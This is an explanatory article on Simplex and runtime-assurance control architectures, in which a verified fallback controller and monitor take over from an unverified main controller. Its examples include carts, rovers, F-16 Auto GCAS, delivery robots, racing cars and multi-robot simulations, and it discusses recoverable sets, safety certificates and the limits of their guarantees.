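# Simplex architectures and backup controllers: when can a fallback be counted on?

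## How a fallback design works and what it assumes

The Simplex architecture is a control system design in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one. The complex main controller, which may be a neural network, a large body of flight software or a human pilot, runs the machine nearly all of the time. Nobody has verified the main controller, meaning nobody has shown by proof or exhaustive testing that it never issues a dangerous command. The simple fallback controller performs less well, but engineers understand it thoroughly enough to verify it. A third component, the monitor, watches the machine and decides which controller runs it.

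Engineers use the term runtime assurance for the wider practice of checking and overriding an unverified controller while it runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial survey, explains why the approach is appealing. Commercial aviation rules accept a dangerous failure only if it occurs less than about once in a billion flight hours, and existing methods can seldom show this for a large neural network. With a fallback design, engineers verify the monitor and the fallback instead, and they can later replace the main controller without repeating the proof. But the machine's safety then depends on a fallback that is idle almost all the time. It has to be available when danger arises, and it has to work once it takes control.

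### One control cycle

Control engineers describe a machine by its state, a list of numbers that is enough to predict what the machine will do next under a given command. For a cart on a straight track, these numbers are its position and speed. A controller is a rule that turns the state into a command. In each cycle of a digital controller, sensors measure the state, the controller computes a command, and the motors or brakes carry it out until the next cycle begins, perhaps a tenth of a second later. If x is the state and u is the command, a function F describes the machine's physics by giving the next state, F(x, u).

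In each cycle of a Simplex system, the main controller proposes a command. The monitor computes the state the command would lead to and checks whether the fallback, if it took over in that state, could keep the machine safe from then on. The states that pass this test make up the recoverable set. If the predicted state passes, the monitor sends the proposed command to the machine. If not, it sends the fallback's command instead. The monitor checks the next state because once the present state fails the test, the fallback can no longer be relied on to keep the machine safe.

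Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall and can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second. It is 2.2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, so it needs 2 metres to stop and has 20 centimetres to spare. The main controller proposes full acceleration. After one control cycle of 0.1 seconds, the cart would be 1.995 metres from the wall at 2.1 metres per second, and would need 2.205 metres to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the command and brakes, without having to analyse how the main controller chose it. The cart ends the cycle 2.005 metres from the wall at 1.9 metres per second and needs 1.805 metres to stop, so it still has 20 centimetres to spare.

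Some runtime assurance systems change the proposed command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe, instead of making a hard switch. This gives smoother motion but takes more computation. Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish two uses of a fallback. A recovery controller handles the emergency and returns control as soon as it can, while a reversionary controller takes over permanently and finishes the task more simply. They advise against adding either where a simple controller would meet the requirements by itself, because runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker.

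Engineers have reinvented the scheme many times, and its parts have many names. The main controller is also called the primary, advanced, nominal, complex or performance controller. The fallback is also called the backup, recovery, reversionary, safety or high-assurance controller, and the monitor is often called the decision module. The term "baseline controller" is ambiguous because it means the fallback in some papers and the main controller in others.

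### Sha's argument for a simple core

Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They wanted to let engineers upgrade the control software of a running plant without putting the plant at risk if the new version failed. In 2001 Sha published the general case for the design in IEEE Software, in an article titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The article questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust, so that several teams should write the same program and a majority vote among the versions should decide the output. Because budgets are finite, every extra version takes effort away from the others.

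A simple model shows how dividing development effort affects reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a given time t. The usual formula is R(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. It also appears in University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on Sha's. Suppose the failure rate rises with a program's complexity C and falls with the effort E spent on it, so that R = e^(−C/E) over a mission of fixed length. A program with C/E = 0.1 then completes its mission with probability 0.90. If the same effort is divided among three teams that each write their own version, each program has a reliability of 0.74, and a majority vote raises the total to only 0.83, even if the three fail independently. If the effort is instead divided equally between one complex program and a fallback a tenth as complex, the complex program's reliability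 drops to 0.82, but the fallback's is 0.98. With a perfect monitor, safety depends only on the fallback.

Diversity does improve reliability in some cases under the model. At C/E = 0.01, the three-way vote has a reliability of 0.997, compared with 0.990 for the single program, as long as the failures are independent. Simplex relies on a more modest claim, which holds in both cases, that the same effort yields more reliability in a simple component than in a complex one.

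Sha's 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the division of labour with a hypothetical sorting task. Engineers have verified bubble sort, a slow and very simple method, but cannot verify a faster program. They let the fast program work on the list only through a verified piece of code that can reorder items but cannot add, delete or change them. When the fast program finishes, a checker runs through the list once to confirm the order. If the order is wrong, or if a timer runs out before the fast program finishes, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program contains, and the user knows the longest possible wait.

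Control is harder than sorting because a fallback controller must start from whatever speed, height and heading the main controller has left. After a failed sort, bubble sort can start again from an intact list, and only time is lost. There is also usually no test for whether a single steering command is correct. In Sha's design, the monitor therefore rejects a command if it might take the machine outside the region that the simple controller can stabilise, and otherwise accepts it without proof that it is correct.

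Sha's examples come from medicine and aviation. A hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine is a component that no one can verify, but the pump as a whole must still be safe. The Boeing 777 has an elaborate normal controller written for that aircraft and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which by then had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the range of flight that the older laws can handle.

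The idea also works on a much smaller scale. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation under Sha, describes a laboratory where computer-controlled cars, tracked by cameras, sometimes collided. Crenshaw rebuilt the tracking software along Simplex lines. In trials it reported the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. It also gave a confidence level for each position, so that a car could stop when its location was in doubt.

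### The F-16 that recovered itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, uses the same design with a human pilot as the main controller. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed it over nearly three decades to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such accidents account for 26 per cent of the service's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

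In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes how the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) works. Its software continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile drawn from onboard elevation data. As soon as the predicted path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at a nominal 5 g until it is clear of the ground. This is the F-16's only recovery manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots already knew it from training, which helped them trust it.

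The designers made the system act late on purpose. They ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", because pilots would switch off a device that kept taking over the controls. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from many angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers used the results to decide that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a pull-up would clear the ground.

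On 5 May 2016 two F-16s of the Arizona Air National Guard were practising air combat. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* reports that the student pilot was flying his first exercise in which two aircraft pass head-on and then try to outmanoeuvre each other. He banked, pulled hard and lost consciousness. The turn reached 8.4 g, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). The jet kept rolling to about 135 degrees, its nose dropped, and it dived from 17,000 feet in full afterburner.

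Aviation Week's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* presents declassified head-up display footage of what followed. Hobbs and colleagues give the altitudes. In less than ten seconds the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000. The instructor first radioed "two recover" as the student passed 12,500 feet, and called again, more urgently, at 11,000, just after a warning voice in the cockpit had said "altitude, altitude". The third call came at 9,000 feet, as Auto GCAS began its recovery. The student came round, by his own account to the word "recover", and pulled on the stick as well. Lockheed Martin notes that this added g to the automatic pull. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

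On those figures, the jet was losing more than 900 feet per second on average, so the remaining height was about three seconds of dive. The automatic pull alone would have left less height, because the student's extra g tightened the turn. The rescue is good evidence that the monitor fired and the manoeuvre began in time, but weaker evidence of how much margin the fallback has by itself.

When Ocho met the test team that August, the Air Force credited the system with saving four pilots. By June 2023 it had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft, according to *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023). Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* covers two similar rescues about six months apart. More than 600 US F-16s have the system, by Lockheed Martin's count, and the F-35 received it in 2019. The US Navy is about to install it on its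 Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reported in September 2026. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Taiwan lost an F-16V in the sea in January 2026 and then pressed the US Air Force to speed up installation on Taiwan's jets. New flight software became available for testing in July, according to the Taiwanese daily 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

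A list of rescues contains only successes, so it cannot give a success rate. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the system's developers at AFRL, estimates that the design can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, but this figure cannot be calculated from the number of rescues.

The roles can also be reversed, with software as the main controller and a human pilot as the fallback. On the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out autonomous flight software, the software must stay inside limits tighter than the aircraft's own. Castrejon reports that control passes to the pilot if the software exceeds them.

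### The same idea in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward. A control engineer would call the policy a controller. Some of the actions the agent tries are dangerous. Designers can penalise these through the reward, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that the right size of penalty is hard to find and that no penalty guarantees safe behaviour in operation. Designers can instead use a shield, a component that blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions. The agent is then the main controller, the shield is the monitor, and the backup policy, the rule that supplies the substitute action, is the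 fallback.

### What the designs guarantee, and on what conditions

Hobbs and colleagues write that if a runtime assurance system meets its specification, the whole system is safe for all time, "regardless of the chosen primary controller". The proof for the one-cycle scheme uses a set of states in which no safety rule is broken and from which the fallback always leads to another state in the set. Mathematicians call such a set invariant under the fallback. The machine must start inside it. In each cycle, if the main controller's command passes the check, the monitor has confirmed that the next state is in the set. If the command fails, the fallback acts from inside the set and keeps the machine there. By induction, the machine never leaves the set, whatever sequence of commands the main controller proposes.

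In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues proved a safety rule for machines that move continuously while the monitor samples them at intervals. They checked the proof with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step. The rule has three conditions. The system must be safe at the start. Every run of the main controller between two samples must remain safe and, if the monitor then calls for a switch, must end in a state fit for handover. From any such state, the fallback must keep the system safe for as long as it runs.

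The guarantee holds "whatever the main controller does" only under certain assumptions. In one of their examples, a drone follows another while keeping a minimum distance, and the following drone's controller is a black box. The proof still assumes upper and lower limits on both drones' speeds. It also requires the monitor to sample often enough, which the team discovered while working on the proof. The main controller's behavior is therefore unrestricted only within the limits that the engineers have written into their model of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues add that the guarantee no longer holds when the real machine departs far from the model.

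Sha's position paper lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component runs on time, and it works correctly despite the faults the designers allowed for. These properties concern the computer. The moving machine adds further conditions, for a total of five.

1. The system starts in a state from which the fallback works, and it stays among such states. A jet in a vertical dive 500 feet above the ground has not yet hit anything, but no pull-up will save it.

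2. The monitor notices danger, and the switch takes effect, in time. The cart in the earlier example braked at once. Real sensors, computers and brakes each take a while, and the whole delay from the onset of danger until the fallback's command acts on the machine is the reaction time. At 2 metres per second the cart uses up its 20 centimetres of margin in a tenth of a second.

3. Switching does no harm. A sudden roll and a 5 g pull would be dangerous for an aircraft connected to a tanker, so Auto GCAS must not fire during aerial refuelling.

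4. The fallback ends in a state that the system can hold. A cart at rest stays at rest. An F-16 cannot stop in mid-air, and Auto GCAS gives the aircraft back once it is clear of the terrain, which settles the matter only if the pilot is by then awake.

5. Nothing disables the switch or the fallback. An F-16 pilot can turn Auto GCAS off. The system also stands down when a subsystem that it relies on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

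## The states from which the fallback still works

The monitor checks each proposed command against a recoverable set of states. Let b(x) be the command that the fallback gives in state x, and let F(x, b(x)) be the state that follows. A set R is recoverable if no state in R breaks a safety rule and R is invariant under the fallback, meaning that F(x, b(x)) is in R whenever x is. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition and points out that the union of two recoverable sets is also recoverable. There is therefore one largest recoverable set, which contains all the others. Engineers can seldom find it exactly, so they prove that some smaller set is recoverable and have the monitor use that one.

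The safe set contains every state in which no rule is broken now, so it is larger than the set of states from which the fallback still works. Miller and colleagues use an example with three states, called here home, brink and crash, to show why a monitor that checks only the safe set can fail. The fallback can keep the machine at home, but from the brink every command leads to a crash. When the main controller proposes to move from home to the brink, the monitor finds no broken rule at the brink and allows the move, which makes a crash unavoidable. Looking a fixed number of steps ahead does not solve the problem, because a crash can become unavoidable more steps in advance than the monitor checks. Miller and colleagues also found violations of this kind in simulations of vehicles that follow a leader closely.

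### A rover in front of an obstacle

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a ground rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as possible. If braking begins at once, the rover stops within a distance of v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 4 m/s with a deceleration of 2 m/s², that distance is 4 metres.

Suppose an obstacle is 3 metres ahead of the rover. The state is safe because the rover has not touched anything. But it is not recoverable, because the rover will hit the obstacle at 2 metres per second even if the fallback takes over now.

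The margin is h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle and v²/(2a) is the braking distance. Under full braking, both distances shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant, and a rover that starts braking with h = 1 metre stops 1 metre short of the obstacle. The recoverable set is every state where h is positive.

Suppose rain halves the braking to 1 metre per second each second. At 4 metres per second, the rover now needs 8 metres to stop, but the monitor still uses the set that engineers certified on dry ground. When the rover is 5 metres from the obstacle, the monitor calculates 1 metre to spare. If the fallback takes over there, the rover hits the obstacle at about 2.4 metres per second. The proof is logically valid and the monitor works as designed, but both rely on a value of a that is too high for wet ground.

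### Neighbouring sets

Several other sets resemble the recoverable set, and papers name them inconsistently. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, uses "constraint set" for the states that satisfy every constraint and "safe set" for the states from which the robot can keep satisfying them forever.

The region of attraction of a controller is the set of states from which the machine eventually settles at a chosen resting point. Settling does not guarantee safety, because a robot arm may hit a person on its way to rest. Nor is it necessary for safety, since an aircraft that circles at a constant height never settles and may be safe. But a region of attraction that is invariant and contains no forbidden state is also a recoverable set, so many methods for computing recoverable sets come from the study of stability.

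The viability kernel contains every state from which some controller could keep the machine safe. A rover 3 metres from a small rock, too close to stop, might still be able to steer round it. If so, its state is in the viability kernel but outside the recoverable set of a fallback that can only brake. If the obstacle is instead a wall across the whole corridor, and no controller can do better than brake, the rover is in an inevitable collision state. Such a state is safe for the moment but lies outside the viability kernel.

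The recoverable set lies inside the viability kernel, which lies inside the safe set. The gap between the recoverable set and the kernel depends on the fallback, and it can lead a monitor to block a safe main controller. Miller and colleagues show this by changing their three-state example so that the main controller leads from the brink back to home, which makes it safe to run forever. A monitor that uses the recoverable set still never lets it run, because the fallback would crash from the brink.

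When machines share a space, whether one can recover also depends on what the others do. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines a recoverable set for each pair of neighbouring robots and splits the limit on the pair's motion equally between the two robots. If both robots stay within their shares, the pair stays recoverable without negotiation. The split rules out some safe combinations, such as one robot braking hard while the other continues.

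### Computing the set before deployment

The rover's recoverable set can be written as a one-line formula, but most machines have no such formula, so engineers compute an approximation before deployment. The approximation must lie entirely inside the true recoverable set, because wrongly including even one state can invalidate the proof.

The most exact method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Engineers lay a grid over all the states and choose a function g(x) that is negative where a safety rule is broken and otherwise gives the distance to the nearest violation. They then work backwards in time, replacing the current value V(x) at each grid point with the smaller of g(x) and the value at the next state, assuming the best command and the worst disturbance. When the values stop changing, the points where V is zero or more form the viability kernel. The same calculation with the fallback's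 command instead of the best command gives the recoverable set. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables need a trillion points, and a common model of a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) has twelve variables.

A method that takes much less computation uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that always decreases while the fallback is in control. The usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where x is the deviation from the resting point and P is a matrix. For a linear model, in which the state changes at the rate Ax, engineers find P by solving AᵀP + PA = −Q for some positive definite matrix Q. The states with V(x) ≤ c fill an ellipsoid. Since V only decreases, the machine cannot leave the ellipsoid, and engineers make c as large as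 they can without including a forbidden state. At runtime the monitor needs only a few multiplications to check whether V(x) ≤ c. But an ellipsoid is symmetric, so a nearby obstacle on one side also excludes states on the other side from which the fallback would work. If engineers use one ellipsoid for every road surface or load, it must be small enough for the worst of them.

Barrier certificates allow other shapes. A barrier certificate is a function h that is negative in every forbidden state and cannot fall from positive to negative under the fallback. Formally, dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0, where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. On the boundary, where h = 0, this reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0, so h cannot be falling. The rover's margin works the same way.

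Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) based a design now called Barrier-based Simplex on this idea in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. They start with the largest Lyapunov ellipsoid that fits within the permitted states and use an optimiser to expand it step by step. The optimiser proves that expressions are never negative by writing them as sums of squares, so it works only if the equations of motion are polynomials or can be rewritten as polynomials. The team derives the switching rule from the finished certificate. The monitor uses a Taylor expansion to extrapolate h one control cycle ahead from its present value and derivatives, then subtracts the largest possible error. The fallback takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the state is about to leave the range for which the error bound holds.

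Damare and colleagues tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network. The main controller was a neural network that regulated the voltage from solar panels, which had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. To measure how early the monitor acts, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after an average of 127.4 control cycles. Without the switch, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 cycles, about 9 milliseconds later. At the switch, the voltage was 0.46 per cent below the limit, and the equations behind the certificate differed from the more detailed simulator by at most 0.08 per cent in voltage. In a simulator, at least, the set was therefore tight and the model error was smaller than the margin.

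Reachability analysis can also follow whole groups of states forwards. The software starts with a small box of states and computes a tube that contains every state the machine could reach from there under the fallback. If the tube avoids all forbidden states and ends in a region that engineers have already certified, the whole box joins the recoverable set. If not, the software cuts the box into smaller ones and tests those. The resulting set can have any shape. But the software has to enclose each curved group of states in a simpler shape, which adds states the machine can't reach. These extra states accumulate along the tube, so a box may fail the test even though every state in it is recoverable.

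All these methods usually underestimate the recoverable set. This is harmless for safety, but the monitor treats every state outside the certified set as lost, so it switches to the fallback when nothing is wrong. Each needless takeover reduces performance. In the simplest microgrid set-up, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds on average, while the fallback took 102. Finding some certified set is easy, since a robot at rest among fixed obstacles can stay safe by never moving, but finding a useful one is harder. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype driverless cars that failed to find a provably safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the exit ramp instead.

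Miller and colleagues avoid computing the set by training the monitor with reinforcement learning. The monitor is rewarded for using the main controller, and the penalty for unsafe states outweighs any reward it could collect. In most of their simulated scenarios, the main controller ran for a larger share of the time than with the lookahead methods, often by more than 50 per cent. However, their safety proof covers only an exactly optimal policy, and training gives an approximation.

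### Several fallbacks with overlapping sets

A better approximation cannot make the set larger than the fallback allows. Adding fallbacks can enlarge it, because the main controller may continue as long as any one of them could still rescue the machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a wheeled robot for parcel deliveries. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path, as it would on a pavement. The fallbacks were versions of a standard steering method that aims at a point some distance ahead on the path.

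The team described the state with two numbers, the robot's sideways distance from the path and the error in its heading. They first certified a small ellipsoid around the path, then used reachability analysis to find the boxes of states from which the robot returns to that ellipsoid within 3.5 seconds without straying more than 1 metre. Because sharp bends make recovery harder, they repeated this for narrow ranges of path curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor uses only the sets that match the bends ahead, which together allow more states than a single set for all bends. The certification took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. The team chose two fallbacks from 24 candidates, one that drives at 1 metre per second and has a larger set, and another that drives at 1.5 metres per second and recovers faster.

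In simulations that used the same equations as the certification, the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per set-up. With the slower fallback alone, the monitor switched at an average of 41 centimetres from the path. With both fallbacks, it switched at an average of 44 centimetres, and the robot never went more than 97 centimetres from the path. By this measure, adding the second fallback gave the main controller about 8 per cent more room.

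The real robot strayed by more than 11 metres in the worst case when the monitor checked one control cycle ahead, which had been enough in those simulations. The equations assumed that the robot takes up any commanded speed and turning rate at once, and they left out wheel slip, limits on acceleration and motor delays. The team compensated by making the monitor look further ahead. In a more realistic simulator, ten cycles, or half a second, had been enough. On the real robot, ten cycles were enough for either fallback alone, with a largest deviation of 94 centimetres. With both fallbacks, the robot broke the 1-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions and reached 1.11 metres. These violations occurred when it switched to the faster fallback during a recovery. With fifteen cycles, the deviation stayed below 69 centimetres in every set-up.

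Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network drive a city route, with both fallbacks and a lookahead of twelve cycles. In three runs the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path and needed about one short intervention per run. This shows that the design can work in practice, but the certified set alone did not protect the robot. It also needed a margin, which the team found by trial and error.

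### Certifying the recovery instead of the deployed behaviour

Many safety methods prove that the machine stays inside a set of states while its everyday controller is running, perhaps with corrections. This requires a model that is accurate throughout the set, including at its edge, where tyres begin to slide and data are scarce. To avoid this, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, follow the Simplex principle: they require proof only about the fallback, which they call the recovery mode, and leave the deployed controller uncorrected until the switch. They add a certificate that engineers can also use to determine how fast the machine recovers and how much disturbance it can tolerate.

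The certificate rests on contraction, the property that neighbouring paths of a system draw together over time. The fallback follows a reference path, for example a cautious line round a racetrack. Engineers look for a matrix M, which may vary with state and time and defines a distance between states, such that

Ṁ + AᵀM + MA ⪯ −2γM.

Here A describes how the fallback's motion changes with small changes in state, Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along that motion, and γ is a positive number. The sign ⪯ means that the inequality between the matrices holds in every direction. The condition means that small gaps between paths close at a rate of at least γ. Engineers then take the tube of all states within a distance r of the reference path. They check that every state in the tube is safe and that the fallback never needs a stronger command there than the motors or brakes can deliver.

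Under these conditions, the paper's first theorem states that a switch at time τ from anywhere in the tube leads to

L(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t−τ)) L(τ),

where L is the distance from the reference path. The machine also stays safe from then on. To see why, consider a state on the edge of the tube, where L = r. The distance is shrinking there at a rate of at least γr, so the machine moves inwards and can never get out. A second theorem adds disturbances and model errors. If together they push the machine outwards at a rate of at most γr, it still cannot leave the tube, though it may no longer return all the way to the reference path. The product γr is therefore the margin for error.

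Berrueta and colleagues' claim that the deployed controller needs no model at all holds after the switch. Before the switch, safety depends on the machine being inside the tube, which the monitor checks only at intervals. To rule out an escape between checks, the proof assumes a limit on how sharply the distance can change under the deployed controller.

A two-variable system with a known viability kernel shows how much of the kernel the method misses. An optimiser enlarged a simple tube in eight steps until it covered 82.9 per cent of the kernel's area. The same comparison is impossible for a twelve-variable quadrotor, because its exact kernel cannot be obtained.

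The quadrotor test was a simulated race past an obstacle of uncertain size. The deployed controller followed a fast plan that assumed a radius of 0.30 metres, but the true obstacle measured between 0.66 and 0.80 metres from its centre to its surface. The fallback followed a detour that allowed for the full 0.80. In all 20 trials the drone switched in time and reached its goal, in 5.2 seconds on average. A rival method that continuously blends the commands of the same two controllers was also safe every time but took 6.7 seconds. A standard filter without a fallback crashed in all 20 trials, but the team had given it the wrong obstacle size, so only the comparison with the blending method is informative. The tube allowed at most 8 centimetres of deviation in position, and with γ at 0.14 per second the guaranteed distance takes about five seconds to halve. No drone left its tube, even though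 the simulated gusts were stronger than the second theorem allows for, which suggests that the theorem's limit is stricter than necessary.

The team then tested the method on a full-size racing car at Putnam Park in Indiana, in the rain, at up to 20 metres per second. The deployed controller followed an aggressive line, and the fallback followed a conservative one. The onboard computer used simplified formulas for the distance and for the best moment to switch. In one corner, it predicted that in 1.68 seconds the car would leave the states from which recovery was certified, and scheduled the switch for 0.75 seconds from then. All eight recoveries in 30 minutes succeeded. The median total error, which adds the sideways distance in metres to its rate of change in metres per second, fell from 0.38 to 0.04.

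These recoveries began well inside the tube, which contained all states with 0.5e² + 1.5s² ≤ 1, where e is the sideways error and s its rate of change. In the recovery that the paper describes in detail, both stayed below 0.5, so the left-hand side was at most half the limit. The run shows that the switch and the fallback work together on a wet track, but it does not test whether the car could have recovered from the edge of the tube.

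### When the model is wrong at the edge

Berrueta and colleagues criticize methods that certify the deployed controller for depending on unreliable models, but the objection applies to fallbacks too. At the edge of a recoverable set, the fallback has no margin. The rover needs all of its braking there, and braking at the limit of grip is hard to model. A modeling error at the edge causes a collision, whereas in the middle of the set the fallback has room to correct the same error.

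One option is to build in a margin by certifying the rover for braking at only 1 metre per second each second, which makes the set correct in the rain. On a dry day, however, the monitor then switches to the fallback at 8 metres when 4 would do. Separate sets for separate conditions, such as those that Jäger and colleagues computed for different bends, reduce this excess margin, but the monitor then has to determine which condition applies. The map provides a path's curvature but usually not the grip of a wet patch ahead.

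Shifting the modelling burden to the fallback is a stronger reply, because engineers can choose a gentle fallback that operates mostly in well-understood conditions, such as a cautious racing line that needs less grip than an aggressive one. But the fallback takes over from whatever state the deployed controller has reached, possibly with the tyres already sliding, and the model has to be right about those first moments as well. Berrueta and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as strong as the certificate for the recovery mode.

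Hsu and colleagues answer more generally that a safety guarantee states the conditions under which a system will avoid certain failures, not that the system is absolutely safe. They say engineers should publish those conditions as part of the design. They are right about what the proofs mean, but the delivery robot's guarantee left out ordinary wheel slip and motor delay, which no operator could have avoided by staying within a stated range of weather or terrain.

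The remaining option is to measure the boundary on the real machine. Berrueta and colleagues propose using every recovery logged in operation as evidence of where the boundary lies, and improving the certificate with that data. Recoveries that only just succeed would be the most useful, but a monitor that switches early, as theirs did in the rain, produces few of them.

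## Checking at every step that an escape plan exists

Engineers can avoid computing the recoverable set by having the monitor check only the state that the machine is about to enter. In each cycle, the monitor simulates the fallback from that state. Hobbs and colleagues call a set tested this way implicit, because nobody has to write down its boundary. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, points out two advantages. The computation for one check grows only in proportion to the length of the simulation, which avoids the exponential computation needed to verify every state in advance. The check also works among obstacles unknown before deployment, provided that the sensors detect them.

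The strongest argument that a fallback can always be available relies on a check before every action. The machine acts only if a verified escape plan will still exist afterwards.

### The induction and its premises

A plan here is a finite list of commands, and a machine that reaches the end of the list repeats the last command forever. A plan is permanently safe in a given state if carrying it out from that state never breaks a safety rule.

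1. The system starts with a stored plan that is permanently safe.
2. A new plan replaces the stored one only after the monitor has confirmed that the new plan is permanently safe.
3. If a new plan fails the check, or the check runs out of time, the machine carries out the next command of the stored plan.
4. Every accepted plan ends in a state that the machine can hold for ever, such as standing still, though a car that stops in a motorway lane may meet this premise only on paper.

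If the stored plan is permanently safe in the present state, then after the machine carries out the first command, the remaining commands form a permanently safe plan for the next state. The machine therefore has a safe plan in the next cycle and, by induction, in every later one, even if no check after the start succeeds. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

The rover brakes at 2 metres per second each second, so it needs 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. It is moving at that speed, 4.5 metres from a wall, and a control cycle lasts 0.1 seconds. The main controller commands constant speed, so the new plan is to hold speed for one cycle and then brake to a stop. After that cycle the rover would be 4.1 metres from the wall, which is enough room to stop, so the plan passes and the rover carries out its first command. In the next cycle the main controller again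 commands constant speed, which would leave only 3.7 metres. The monitor rejects the new plan, and the rover carries out the rest of the old one and stops 10 centimetres from the wall. It would have done the same if the second check had not finished in time.

### Black-Box Simplex

In the original Simplex architecture, engineers must verify the fallback before deployment. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses the induction to remove this requirement. In each cycle, the main controller proposes one command. The fallback then computes a list of commands that begins with the proposed one and is meant to bring the machine to a state that is easy to keep safe. The monitor simulates the whole list and makes it the stored plan if it is permanently safe. The monitor then sends the first command of the stored plan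 to the machine and removes that command from the plan unless it is the only one left.

At worst, a faulty main controller proposes a bad first command, or a faulty fallback follows it with bad ones. In either case, the list of commands fails the check and the machine follows the stored plan. If a controller gets stuck in an infinite loop, the monitor stops waiting after a set time. Engineers can also run the controllers on separate hardware so that a controller crash does not take down the monitor.

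The proof does require a correct monitor, which must now predict the machine's future in every cycle. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, a two-page summary by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, names this extra complexity as the design's main drawback.

The safety proof would hold even if the monitor rejected every new plan, but then the main controller would never run. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the main controller always keeps control. Each command it issues must have a continuation that stays safe forever, the fallback must find such a continuation, and the monitor must recognise it as safe. So a poor fallback reduces performance but does not make the system unsafe.

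The team tested the design on simulated robots that start evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10 and must cross to the opposite side. No two may come within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers use model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem and replans every cycle. The main controller heads for the targets, while the fallback steers all the robots out of the circle. The team deliberately made both unreliable by stopping the optimiser early. The monitor accepted a plan only if the robots' paths no longer crossed at the end, so that they could coast apart indefinitely.

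With seven robots, the fallback proposed crossing paths at the eleventh step, and the stored plan separated the robots safely. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All twelve still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The second test used simulated F-16s flying at 807 feet per second towards the centre of a circle. The fallback consisted of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu covers encounters between two aircraft, so each F-16 ran the networks against every other aircraft and followed the advice for the closest one. The first stored plan had all the aircraft fly in clockwise circles indefinitely. Any later plan had to end with every aircraft's wings nearly level and every pair of aircraft moving apart.

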